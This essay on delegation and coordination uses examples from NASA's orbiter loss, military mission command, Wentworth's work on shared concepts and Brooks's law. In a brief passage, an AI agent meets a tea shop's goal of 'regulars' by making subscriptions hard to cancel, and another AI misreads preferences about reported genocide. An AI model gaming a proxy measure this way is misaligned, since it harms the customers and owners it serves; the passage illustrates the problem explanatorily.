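Brooks worried about interfaces that leave something out, but NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because of a mistake at an interface that had the relevant rule in writing. Lockheed Martin, in Denver, operated the spacecraft, and navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California worked out its course. *Metric mishap caused loss of NASA orbiter* (Lloyd, 1999) put the cost at $125 million.

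The Mars Climate Orbiter used spinning flywheels to control which way it pointed, and occasionally fired small thrusters so the wheels could slow down. Each firing also pushed it slightly off course. Software on the ground calculated the size of the push and wrote it to a file for the navigators. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface specification required newton-seconds, the metric unit, but the software wrote pound-seconds. The navigators assumed the figures followed the specification. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so a push listed as 10 was really 44.5 newton-seconds.

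Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected. The orbiter's solar panels were lopsided, so sunlight kept turning it and the flywheels had to compensate. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft every day to cancel this out, but they later dropped the plan, and nobody told the navigators. The orbiter should have passed 226 kilometres above Mars at its closest, but a calculation after the loss put the figure at 57 kilometres. The engineers didn't think it could survive below 80.

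The investigators found several reasons why nobody caught the mistake in time:

- Nobody appeared to have tested the ground software from end to end against the specification, and its developers hadn't had enough training in why the specification mattered.
- Errors in the files' format made them unusable for the first four months. The navigators made their own estimates from emails about when the thrusters had fired, and began using the files only in April 1999.
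- The navigators measured the orbiter's speed from changes in its radio signal, which reveal only movement towards or away from Earth. The thrusters pushed mostly sideways.
- The orbiter calculated the pushes itself, in the correct units, and sent the results to Earth. The navigators didn't learn this until long after launch. They had joined the project shortly before launch, had taken no part in the design reviews, and seem to have assumed that the orbiter was much like an earlier Mars spacecraft.

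Within about a week of starting to use the files, the navigators could see that the figures understated the pushes. But they raised the problem by email instead of through the project's formal system for reporting anomalies, and the team operating the spacecraft didn't understand their concern. On 27 September, four days after the loss, the navigators went over the discrepancies with the spacecraft engineers. The unit error was discovered two days later. The teams had more reason to search after the loss, but they could have had the same conversation in April.

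## Can common training and a stated purpose replace detailed instructions?

A delegator can shorten a briefing without dividing the job any further. If they and the worker have already learned the same vocabulary, one word can replace a paragraph. The delegator can also explain the job's purpose and let the worker decide how to do it.

### A vocabulary for the usual problems

Economists call such a vocabulary a code. Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2006), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, imagine a salesman who finds out what a client needs and an engineer who has to provide it. They can learn only a limited number of words, so one word may have to cover several problems, and the engineer then has to work out which of them the client has. If word $k$ comes up with probability $p_k$ and covers $n_k$ problems, and finding the right one among $n$ costs $d(n)$, the average cost per client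 is

$$D = \sum_k p_k\, d(n_k).$$

Suppose the tea shop has grown, and its payment desk passes complaints to a technician. At this desk, 70% of complaints are about declined cards, and 10% each are about double charges, wrong addresses and lost parcels. The desk and the technician can learn only two words, and the technician has to check every problem that a word could mean. Their best code has one word for declined cards and another for the other three problems. An average complaint then takes 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 checks, compared with four if the desk only reported "a complaint".

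Crémer and colleagues prove that the best code always uses precise words for frequent problems and vague words for rare ones. A small vocabulary therefore helps most when a few problems come up often. If all four complaints were equally common, the best two-word code would take two checks.

The shop also has a delivery desk with its own technician, and 70% of that desk's complaints are about lost parcels. With its own code, this desk also needs 1.6 checks. If it used the payment desk's code, it would need 2.8, because nearly all its complaints would fall under "everything else". The best shared code for both desks has one word for payment problems and one for delivery problems, and needs two checks.

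A common code is worse for each desk's own work, but it lets the technicians help each other. Say that each technician can deal with one complaint a day, and that each desk receives none on a quarter of days, one on half of them and two on the remaining quarter. When one desk has two complaints and the other has none, the idle technician can take the extra one, provided the two can understand each other. If solving a complaint is worth £10, the shop's average daily gain is:

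| Arrangement | Complaints solved per day | Checks per complaint | Gain if a check costs £1 | Gain if a check costs £3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate codes | 1.5 | 1.6 | £12.60 | £7.80 |
| One common code | 1.625 | 2 | £13.00 | £6.50 |
| Separate codes and a translator | 1.625 | about 1.69 | £13.50, less wages | £8.00, less wages |

The common code beats separate ones when checks are cheap, but when they are expensive the shop does better to keep the desks apart and lose the occasional customer. A common code also becomes more attractive if the desks' problems are more similar, or if helping each other brings in more business.

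The translator in the last row takes a complaint in one desk's code and passes it on in the other's. Crémer and colleagues see translating as part of a manager's job, and assume for simplicity that the translator can work out what a vague word meant without effort. Even with that assumption, this shop could afford to pay a translator only 50p a day in the first case and 20p in the second. A company with thousands of complaints might find one worthwhile.

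A technician who serves both desks and learns a separate dialect for each has to split a limited vocabulary between them. If everyone can learn four words, each dialect can have only two, and the technician still needs 1.6 checks. With one common code of four words, every problem has an exact name. Crémer and colleagues prove that dialects are never best in their model, but they call this result "too strong" because a real technician could probably learn more words than the people at the desks.

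Their examples from real companies fit the model reasonably well. In 1994 Microsoft had 18 personnel databases that classified staff in different ways, and business units chose their own categories for financial reports. The manager in Germany objected to a change because the local system captured the nuances of German business. Microsoft introduced common categories anyway, and its chief operating officer, Robert Herbold, later wrote that managers could now easily understand any unit's figures. Herbold worked at head office, which probably gained more from the change than the German office did.

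The four companies that designed the B-2 bomber agreed on rules for describing lines, arcs and surfaces, and on 14 families of parts. Engineers from different companies could then work together directly, with less need for a single authority over them. These conventions were much like the ones that Northrop, one of the four, already used, so the other three presumably had more to learn.

Groups with separate codes may use one word for different concepts without noticing. In April 1994 US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing everyone on board. One of several confusions behind the accident was that the Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft" and the Army's pilots did not.

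### Giving the purpose and leaving out the method

A code works best for problems that people have met before. Army officers can't count on familiar problems, because an enemy is trying to surprise them. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, therefore wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders and leave tactical details to their subordinates. The US Army calls its version of this approach mission command.

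The U.S. Army manual *ADP 6-0* (2019) says that an order should give the mission, the units taking part, a general concept of the operation, each unit's task and minimal coordinating instructions. The order should particularly emphasize why each task matters, but leave out how to do it and anything covered by standard procedures or commonly understood by the force.

The order also contains the commander's intent, which states the operation's wider purpose and the situation the commander wants at the end. The intent may also list a few key tasks for the whole force. The manual suggests keeping it to a brief paragraph at most, which soldiers two levels down should be able to remember without the order in front of them.

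One of its examples is Ulysses Grant's letter to William Sherman in April 1864, during the American Civil War. Grant asked Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army, get as far into enemy territory as possible and damage the enemy's resources for war. He left Sherman free to choose how, writing "in your own way", but wanted to see a plan. Sherman sent one six days later and promised to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general.

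If the plan stops making sense, subordinates should ask whether a different action would further the commander's intent, and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting other units' actions. They should consult the commander if there is time. Otherwise, under the manual, they should act first and report later. The reason, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Creating Effective Command and Control*, is that events can make a task obsolete, but its purpose usually lasts longer.

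Stewart (2009), in *Mission Command*, cites an estimate by the researchers Alberts and Hayes that directives which only set boundaries, as the British Army's tend to, often have about a third of the detail of those that also guide subordinates towards a solution. But such directives don't suit every operation, because a unit can't tell from its purpose when its neighbour will move. According to the U.S. Army manual, landing troops by helicopter or getting several units across a river may need tight central control, because the units have to act in close sequence.

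A purpose also can't replace prohibitions such as the tea shop's rule about phone numbers, and officers seem to neglect such prohibitions. Stewart compares studies that divided intent statements into components, including "anti-goals", or outcomes to avoid. American commanders used anti-goals less than any other component, and Australian officers rated them least important. British officers, who made up their own categories, didn't come up with an equivalent.

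### When events overtake the orders

Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer, tested whether subordinates could use a commander's intent in this way (Shattuck and Woods, 2000, *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*). Four battalion commanders and their staffs wrote orders for a simulated battle, including a statement of intent. Each battalion's four company commanders then wrote their own orders and briefed them to the battalion commander.

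For each battalion, an investigator then devised two events that the orders didn't cover. In one, a company couldn't carry out its mission but could still help achieve the battalion's wider objective. In the other, the company succeeded more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. The researchers judged that the intent statements gave enough information to help in both cases.

The battalion commanders explained what they would expect each company to do. The company commanders thought aloud on video while deciding, and the battalion commanders watched the recordings and judged whether the decisions matched their intent. They accepted 17 of the 32 decisions, but the researchers excluded six of these. In three, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the expected answer by luck. In the other three, the decision differed substantially from the expected one,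 but the battalion commander had accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches, or 34% of all the decisions.

Stewart objects that this measured whether subordinates chose the commander's own solution, when the point of stating an intent is to allow several solutions. The three decisions "along the right lines" may have been what mission command is supposed to produce. Counting them raises the rate to 14 of 32, or 44%, and some of the 15 decisions the battalion commanders rejected may also have fit the intent.

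I would not dismiss matching altogether, though.

 If a company does something that its neighbours didn't expect, it can upset their plans even when its choice serves the overall purpose.

The experiment had no comparison group without intent statements, so it didn't measure how much the statements helped. In the recordings, company commanders whose decisions matched had referred to the intent and to the procedures in the order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units. The others generally didn't mention the intent. Some stuck to their assigned mission while an event nearby put the battalion's objective at risk. One chose a manoeuvre that there wasn't time to complete, an error in tactical knowledge that a clearer statement of purpose would not have corrected.

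The statements themselves were part of the problem. Shattuck and Woods found that the statements often described the method in so much detail that they gave only one route to the goal, which was no help once that route was blocked. Stewart reports a similar finding from the psychologist Gary Klein, who analysed 35 intent statements from US Army exercises. Only eight mentioned higher-level goals, while descriptions of the plan took up more than a third of the text. Klein thought this might be because the exercises didn't include the activities of any higher headquarters.

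### Paying for context in advance

An order can be brief only because someone has already taught soldiers what it leaves out. The U.S. Army manual attributes shared understanding to doctrine and professional education, and describes it as slow to build and "perishable". A brief order between two officers may therefore depend on shared context that the army spent years building beforehand and that serves many operations.

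Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the training gets used. If it takes $T$ hours and saves $s$ hours of briefing on each job it fits, and it fits a fraction $f$ of jobs, it pays for itself after

$$\frac{T}{f s}$$

jobs. A 40-hour course that saves half an hour each time pays off after 80 jobs if it fits all of them, and after 320 if it fits a quarter. Refresher courses and staff turnover push the number up. The tea shop's owner would be unwise to put a freelancer through such a course for one checkout page, but might gain from writing down the house rules for every later developer, or for an AI coding agent that reads them before each task.

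Common training helps least with unfamiliar jobs. In the tea shop example, the payment desk's own code reduces the checks needed for its usual complaints, but a rare complaint takes three checks instead of the two needed under the common code. The desk's code might have no word for a fifth kind of complaint. A stated purpose should help more with surprises, but applying it takes judgement, which workers get mostly from earlier cases.

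Working together may not be enough to develop a shared understanding. The company commanders in Shattuck's experiment had served under their battalion commanders for between a week and 21 months, and there was no sign that those who had served longer matched their commanders' responses more often. With only 16 officers, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Defenders of mission command can reply that armies often practise it badly. The U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* reports that General Townsend, who headed the army's training and doctrine command, acknowledged that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". Armies also have ways to catch misunderstandings before an operation. In a confirmation brief, described in Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose*, subordinates explain how they understand the intent and how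 they plan to carry out their part, so the commander can spot gaps and conflicts between plans.

But Shattuck's company commanders had already explained their orders back, and most of their decisions still didn't match their commander's intent. Explaining a plan back mainly tests whether someone understands what should happen if it works. Shattuck and Woods suggest also testing a subordinate's understanding of the intent with hypothetical situations.

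In *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014) developed a folding card to help company commanders lead discussions with their subordinates. The commander invents a situation, asks "what if" something changed, and has the subordinates explain their answers and reasons. They then discuss where these differ from what the commander would want. In a trial with 166 soldiers in 49 teams, two hours of these discussions made team members' interpretations of the commander's intent more similar. However, the researchers were testing their own card, and it is easier to agree in a discussion than to make good decisions in combat.

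Two hours with three or four people takes about seven person-hours per team. That is little time for a team that will spend months together, but far too much for a job that takes an afternoon. The commander can ask only about events that somebody has thought of. The answers may still help with unforeseen events, because a subordinate who has heard why the commander would give up a hill to save a bridge has learned something about how the commander weighs competing goals.

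## What if delegator and worker divide the world into different concepts?

A short order or a stated purpose works only if both sides understand its words the same way. In *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* (2020), John Wentworth recalls overhearing a web designer ask an engineer for a minor change to a page. The designer said to "put this at the top", but when the engineer did so, everything else moved down. The designer objected that nothing else should move, the engineer replied that it had to, and they argued for about half an hour.

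The designer's software built pages from the bottom up, so adding a block at the top left the others where they were. The engineer's software built pages from the top down, so the same addition pushed all the other blocks down. Both people knew what "top" meant, but they had different ideas of what a page was. A drawing of the finished page would probably have ended the argument sooner.

The tea shop's payment and delivery desks had an easier problem than the designer and engineer. The desks used different words for the same list of complaints, so someone who knew both vocabularies could translate. The designer and engineer had no such list in common. Wentworth calls any person or tool that converts one structure into another an "interface", a broader use of the word than Parnas's.

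One of Wentworth's examples is a fridge that Don Norman, a writer on design, once owned. Its two dials were labelled "freezer" and "refrigerator", but turning either changed the temperature of both compartments, because the fridge had a single cooling mechanism. One dial set the thermostat and the other divided the cold air. Suppose, to simplify, that the machine makes 10 units of cold and sends 60% to the freezer, so the freezer gets 6 and the fresh food 4. To give the freezer 7 without changing the fresh food, the owner has to raise the total to 11 and the freezer's share to about 64%. Raising only the share, to 70%, would leave the fresh food with 3.

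A better label might be enough for a fridge, because the machine is simple. Explaining even the main parts of contract law would take a book, so people hire a lawyer to turn what they want into terms that fit the legal system. Wentworth thinks that tax accountants, lobbyists and programmers do similar translation work, and takes their high pay as evidence that good translators are scarce. Their pay is only a rough measure of that scarcity, since lawyers and accountants also take responsibility for mistakes and often need a licence.

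Organisations also need internal translators. A project manager who sits in on every conversation between designers and engineers can save them half-hour arguments, even if the role looks superfluous. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 made some US military promotions depend on having worked with other branches. According to Wentworth, the top commanders opposed it beforehand and praised it after the first Iraq war. But the Air Force and the Army still meant different things by "aircraft" when the 1994 helicopter accident happened.

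### Wanting something that the worker's model lacks

The designer and engineer could at least look at the same page, but people often want things that nobody can see. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) starts from the fact that what people value mostly depends on latent variables, the unobserved things a model uses to explain observations.

Say the tea shop's owner asks an AI agent to keep "the regulars" happy, meaning the people who come back because they like the shop. The owner can see repeat orders but not why customers place them. An agent that goes only by repeat orders could raise them by making subscriptions hard to cancel. The owner would then see more repeat orders even though the regulars were worse off.

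In a grimmer example from Wentworth, an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks which world they prefer. Some of the worlds contain a genocide in a distant country, but few of the pictures show it. The person ranks these worlds lower only if they see news photographs of mass graves, so the AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news.

The AI should therefore aim at what the person values, rather than at the person's estimate of it. But those values may depend on things that exist only in the person's model of the world. Someone who wants ghosts to be happy doesn't just want to believe that they are, and if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do. The tea shop owner might have the same problem if all the repeat orders come from offices that reorder automatically, because then no group of customers matches what the owner means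 by "the regulars".

Wentworth calls this the pointers problem because a latent variable feels, to the person who has it, like a pointer to a real thing. Solving the problem means working out what, if anything, the variable points to in the world or in another mind's model. An AI that adopts the person's model will share the person's mistakes, but the person's wishes may have no meaning in a more accurate model. Asking the person to approve each action doesn't avoid this, because people can't foresee all the consequences and some actions don't fit their model. Genetic engineering, for example, might have made no sense to a premodern thinker.

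A delegator can usually fill a gap in a brief with a sentence, but may need far more to explain a concept the worker lacks. This is why Wentworth thought that harder tasks might need more and more shared background.

### Can copies of one mind drift apart?

The AI in Wentworth's 2021 story has this problem even with its own copies. They start out identical but may come to organise their knowledge differently as each learns different things. The AI sees only two remedies. It could freeze the structure of the copies' world-models, which would severely limit what they can learn, or fully synchronise them at regular intervals, which would require moving enormous amounts of data.

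Full synchronisation does become expensive quickly. If each of $k$ copies learns $u$ pages a day, and every copy must receive what all the others have learned, they transfer

$$k(k-1)u$$

pages a day. With 100 pages each, that is 9,000 pages for ten copies and 990,000 for a hundred. It also removes much of the benefit of specialising, as in Brooks's project, where every programmer had to keep up with the whole workbook.

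A reader of the story doubted that robust coordination requires full synchronisation and said the claim would need a theorem, which Wentworth didn't offer. The results on communication complexity suggest that full synchronisation is often unnecessary, since two parties can sometimes settle a question about a million digits by exchanging a single bit.

A middle course is to freeze a small shared vocabulary and let everything else change, much as IBM fixed the design rules for System/360. Two copies could check that their vocabularies still matched by exchanging little data. If the definitions take up a million digits, an 80-bit fingerprint is enough to detect a difference with near certainty. If a single digit has changed, the copies can find it in about 20 more rounds by comparing fingerprints of one half, then of half of the part that differs, and so on.

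But the check works only while the two lists have matching entries. Suppose one copy learns that "regulars" covers two groups, households and offices, which behave quite differently. It may then rewrite many definitions at once, and the other copy will have no entries to compare with the new ones. This is the structural divergence that worries the AI in the story. How serious it is depends on whether learning tends to overturn the concepts the copies use with each other or mostly adds detail to them.

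### Concepts that other minds should also have

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is the optimistic answer. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay that argues against the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that a wide variety of minds should converge on certain compact summaries that help with prediction. If this is true, people and AI systems can learn a great deal separately and still share many concepts.

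*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that guarantee that one agent's concept has a counterpart in another's. In their setup, the two agents make the same predictions about two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables.

For a simple case, suppose the tea shop prints a packing slip and a receipt for every order. Both show the order number, and each also has a random code from its own printer. The order number, $\Lambda$, meets two conditions:

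- **Mediation:** given the order number, the slip and the receipt are independent. Anyone who already knows the number can't predict the receipt any better by looking at the slip. In symbols, $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
- **Redundancy:** either document is enough to recover the order number, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

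Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can measure the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, the details of one chunk don't help you predict the details of a distant one. Each of Simon's rooms is like this gas after a few hours, when a thermometer in any cubicle gives the temperature of the whole room.

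Now suppose the shop's developer never thinks about order numbers, and instead explains why slips and receipts match by who clicked "Buy" and when. If this explanation is complete, who clicked and when must determine the order number. Otherwise, someone who knew both would still be unsure of the number, and could learn it from the slip and use it to predict the receipt. The slip and receipt would then not be independent given who clicked and when, so the explanation would be incomplete.

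The same reasoning proves in general that any variable that fully explains what two things have in common also determines anything that can be learned from each of them alone. So if the delegator's concept is a natural latent, any variable the worker uses will determine it, as long as that variable fully explains what the two things have in common.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other kind of concept comes with this guarantee. The worker's variable might be the whole packing slip, which trivially explains everything the slip has in common with the receipt, so a concept that is certain to be translatable must be recoverable from the slip alone. The worker's variable might equally be the whole receipt, so the concept must also be recoverable from the receipt alone. These two requirements make up the redundancy condition.

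The guarantee holds in only one direction, because the developer's variable may contain details that the order number leaves out. If both sides use natural latents for the same pair of things, each latent determines the other, so the two sides can translate both ways.

A delegator with a natural concept only has to indicate which concept is meant, not build it up in the worker's mind. If both sides already have the same million candidates in the same order, naming one takes 20 bits. Wentworth and Lorell argue that children must do something like this, because babies learn words from a handful of examples and so must already have picked out most of the possible meanings. The two sides still have to work out how to match words to concepts, which the theorem doesn't cover.

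### A coin flipped in two long runs

Few real cases are as tidy as the order-number example, so Wentworth and Lorell allow for errors, measured in bits. The mediation error is the information that the two things still share once you know the latent. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after you see only one of the two things.

In their worked example, someone flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then does the same again. The coin's bias, meaning its chance of landing heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The majority in the first run is usually easy to guess from the second, and the average uncertainty is 0.058 bits. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about three percentage points, so the majority is in real doubt only if the bias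 lies between about 47% and 53%. The bias is in that range 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then roughly one bit.

Given the bias, the two runs are independent, so the mediation error is zero. The theorem then says that the bias determines the majority to within

$$0 + 2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12$$

bits, and a more careful calculation halves this. Someone who thinks about the coin's bias can therefore almost always work out what someone else means by "a mostly-heads coin". But "mostly heads" is not enough to recover the bias, and neither concept fully meets both conditions:

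| Concept | Does it explain everything the runs share? | Can you recover it from one run? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact bias | Yes | Only to within a few percentage points |
| Which side came up more often | No, about 2.9 of the 3.9 bits they share are left over | Almost always |

The bias does meet a weaker form of redundancy, which requires only that the second run add little to what the first revealed about the bias. Here it adds about half a bit. In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever a concept meets the weaker conditions, some concept meets the strict ones almost as well. An update to the forum version of *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in that proof, but the translation theorems don't depend on the proof. About a year later Lorell, working with AI models, found a new proof and had a computer check it.

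The new proof allows the total error to grow by a factor of up to 1,771, which others have since cut to 96. For the coin, the bias has a total error of about one bit under the weaker conditions, so the proof guarantees a strict concept with an error of at most about 96 bits. That bound is too loose to be useful, because the two runs share only 3.9 bits. The true factor may be closer to 2, which would lower the bound to a useful 2 bits or so.

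### What the guarantee rests on

The translation theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the things in question, but delegators often hire experts because experts predict better. Wentworth and Lorell showed in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) that even agents whose predictions are close by a standard measure can have completely different natural latents.

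Their counterexample is a line that carries a million random bits. One agent is almost certain that the output matches the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's theory a chance of about one in a million billion. The agents' predictions count as only about 50 bits apart, because 50 bits of evidence would persuade either agent of the other's view. But the first agent's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, while the second's is empty because that agent expects the input and output to have nothing in common.

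Some readers didn't see this as a defect, since a short scientific abstract can change how a researcher thinks about a whole field. The example is also mildly encouraging for delegators, because a very short message from a trusted source, such as "it works", could close a gap of a million bits. Fifty bits is only about six characters of text, though it is hard to know which message to send. Wentworth and Lorell also found another way to construct the latents that leaves the two agents differing by only about 100 bits on what each value of a latent would imply. They proved a general bound for this construction, but the bound gets weaker as the number of variables grows.

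The theorem also assumes that each side's model fully explains why the two things go together. Suppose the tea shop's complaints and refunds both rise in December because of one unreliable courier. A new developer may have noticed that they rise together without knowing about the courier. The developer's model then has nothing that matches the owner's concept of the courier, so the owner has to explain it.

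Both sides must also divide what they observe into the same parts. If the owner compares one customer's spring and autumn orders, the common factor is mostly that customer's taste, whereas if the developer compares different customers' orders from the same week, it is the weather or a sale. Wentworth expects one division to be more natural in the physical world, because things mostly affect their neighbours in space and time. But physicists also use quantities such as the centre of mass, which combine information from every part of an object.

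Finally, there may be no natural latent to find. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), whose author is studying the theory and is broadly sympathetic to it, objects that Wentworth and Lorell keep using gases, dogs and biased coins as examples and very rarely discuss concepts as fuzzy as friendship, loyalty or beauty. Delegators often care about fuzzy concepts. When a page's owner asks a worker to "make the page friendlier", there is no obvious pair of observable things that would each reveal what the owner means.

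A commenter on that essay wondered whether even "chair" is a natural concept. Rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them, so a mind with no interest in sitting might never group them together. Another commenter raised the example of honesty. Most people wouldn't call someone dishonest for setting a trap for ants, or perhaps for ambushing an enemy in war, but waving a white flag to lure soldiers into the ambush is different. A third replied that both sides want surrender to remain a reliable signal. If so, the concept of honesty depends partly on what people need from one another, and an AI with different needs might not count the same acts as dishonest.

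### Do minds in fact converge?

Wentworth and Lorell think that concepts largely converge in practice. Besides the speed at which babies learn words, they point out that researchers have found what look like human concepts inside neural networks, the type of program behind current AI models. They add that engineers can often merge parts of different networks successfully, and that a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues suggests modern networks arrive at similar internal representations.

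This evidence supports convergence among people and current AI models better than it supports convergence among minds in general. People have similar brains, bodies and needs. Language models learn largely from text that people wrote, so they may pick up human concepts from the text rather than find them independently in the world. Which explanation is right matters little to someone delegating to a current language model, but it matters more for AI systems that learn mainly from other kinds of data or keep learning long after their training on human text.

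In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan reviewed Wentworth's work and criticised its progress, its relevance to AI alignment and its research methods. By then, almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis, nobody had run a major experiment on it.

More recent work on AI models shows that a concept can be present but hard to isolate. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) examined methods that break a model's internal activity into separate features. Each feature typically responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Changing one feature often affected several concepts, even under idealised conditions. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees only that the information is somewhere in the other model. But it means a delegator can't count on finding "regulars" in a single place and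 adjusting it there.

Models may also have useful concepts that people have no words for. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* argues that existing human languages can't adequately describe what goes on inside models, and proposes coining new words that people and models can both use. People would have to learn each new word before it saved them any explanation, so coining one makes the most sense for a concept that comes up often.

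## How do coordination costs grow as an organisation adds people?

Everyone who joins a project has to learn its goals, tools and vocabulary, and then keep up with what the others are doing. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks counted these as separate costs because they grow at different rates. Training costs about the same for each newcomer, so ten newcomers cost ten times as much as one. Talking can grow much faster. If every part of a job has to fit with every other part, a team of $n$ people contains

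$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs who need to talk. That is 45 pairs for 10 people and 1,225 for 50, so five times as many people have 27 times as many conversations.

To see what this could do to a team, suppose each conversation takes up 2% of both people's working week, or about 48 minutes. The team then gets as much done as $n[1 - 0.02(n-1)]$ people who never had to talk:

| People in the team | Share of the week each spends talking | Work done, in full-time people |
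|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 8.2 |
| 25 | 48% | 13 |
| 40 | 78% | 8.8 |
| 50 | 98% | 1 |

The 26th person adds nothing, and everyone who joins after that slows the team down.

Few real teams need this much coordination, because few have something to settle between every pair of members. Brooks thought cotton pickers hardly need to talk, so twice as many can finish in half the time. He put programming near the other extreme.

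### When does adding people make a late project later?

Brooks's law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." His example is a job of 12 person-months, which three people are supposed to finish in four months. They take two months to do the first month's work, so nine person-months remain. Without more people, they would need three more months and finish a month late.

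Two months into the project, the manager adds two people to the team of three. One of the original three spends a month training them, so only two people do planned work that month. They complete two of the remaining nine person-months, and the full team of five completes the other seven in 1.4 months. The project takes 4.4 months in total, compared with five if the manager had added nobody, so training alone doesn't make it later.

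Brooks also accounted for dividing the job again, five ways instead of three, which wastes some finished work and makes testing longer. He concluded that the product would be "just as late" as if nobody had joined. That requires the extra work to total exactly three person-months. The project finishes later than it would have without the new people only if the total is higher.

The same reasoning gives a general condition. Say that the existing team would need $D$ more months, that $m$ people join, that their training takes $t$ months and occupies $h$ experienced people, and that dividing the job again creates $x$ person-months of extra work. Adding people then delays the project if

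$$t(m+h) + x > mD.$$

The left side is the work the change adds, and the right side is the work the newcomers could do in the remaining time if they needed no training. In Brooks's example this is $3 + x > 6$. If the team had a year left instead of three months, the extra work $x$ would have to exceed 21 person-months rather than 3. Brooks's law is therefore most plausible close to the deadline, or when newcomers take a long time to train. Brooks himself introduced the law with the words "oversimplifying outrageously".

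Some projects are too large for a small team to finish in time. Brooks estimated that IBM's OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years. He imagined ten excellent programmers, each seven times as productive as an average one, and generously assumed another sevenfold gain from having fewer people to coordinate. They would still have needed ten years, by which time the product might have been obsolete.

Fred Brooks favoured a compromise proposed by Harlan Mills, in which each team of ten works like a surgical team. One programmer, the "surgeon", designs and writes the program. The others help, for example by testing it, editing the documentation or building tools. If 200 people formed 20 such teams and one person spoke for each team, there would be 190 pairs of spokespeople, compared with 19,900 pairs if everybody talked to everybody.

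### What a hierarchy saves

A full hierarchy needs even fewer links, only $n-1$ for $n$ people, because everyone except the head has one manager. For example, if every manager has ten direct subordinates, an organisation with a head, 10 department managers, 100 team leaders and 1,000 workers has 1,111 people and 1,110 links. Linking every pair of them would take 616,605. Adding another layer would make room for ten times as many workers, so the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the organisation's size.

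In exchange, messages have further to travel. A message between workers in different departments goes up three steps and down three. If each step takes a day and loses a tenth of the remaining important content, the message arrives after six days with 53% of its important content.

The head can also become a bottleneck. If each worker sent one message a week to another worker chosen at random, about 900 of the 1,000 messages would pass through the head. A hierarchy therefore works well only if people mostly need to talk to their own team, or if managers can pass on short summaries. Herbert Simon's example of a building met both conditions, since only a room's average temperature affected the room next door.

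### Passing up only the exceptions

Managers can also save time by hearing only about unusual problems. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, showed that a hierarchy is a natural way to do this when it is costly to find out who can solve a given problem. It works as follows:

1. Workers learn to solve the most common problems.
2. A worker who can't solve a problem passes it to a helper, who has learned to solve rarer ones.
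3. If the helper can't solve it either, it goes to a specialist at the next level.

If everyone knew in advance who could solve which problems, the worker could go straight to the right person and the organisation would not need levels.

Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and can solve 80% of them, and that helping with one takes a tenth of a day. Each worker then uses $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$ of a helper's day, so one helper can serve

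$$\frac{1}{0.1 \times 0.2} = 50$$

workers. Only one person in 51 has to learn how to handle the rarer problems, which greatly reduces how much the organisation has to teach. If the work is so new that workers can't solve any of the problems themselves, a helper can serve only ten.

If helpers in turn solve 80% of what reaches them, 4% of all problems go up to the next level, where one specialist can serve 250 workers. A specialist at the level above that can serve 1,250. The helpers and specialists at every level together come to at most

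$$\frac{1}{50} + \frac{1}{250} + \frac{1}{1250} + \dots = \frac{1}{40}$$

of the number of workers, however large the organisation gets. In this example, the cost of helping grows in proportion to the number of workers, and not with its square.

In practice, a helper needs some slack, because with 50 workers the helper would be busy all the time and any run of difficult problems would create a queue that never cleared. Under the simplest standard model of queues, a worker with a question would wait 0.4 days on average if the helper served 40 workers, and 0.9 days if the helper served 45.

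The arrangement also depends on workers recognising which problems they can't solve. A worker who mistakes an exception for a routine case won't pass it to the helper.

Economists have since used models like this to study wage inequality, international trade and the growth of firms. In *Knowledge-Based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg reviewed the early empirical studies and reported that they confirmed the importance of how firms organise. Their finding supports the general idea more than it supports any particular span of control.

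Adam Smith thought the size of the market limits how finely an organisation can divide knowledge among specialists, since a village can't keep a full-time hinge maker busy. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992) that the cost of coordinating specialists often sets a tighter limit.

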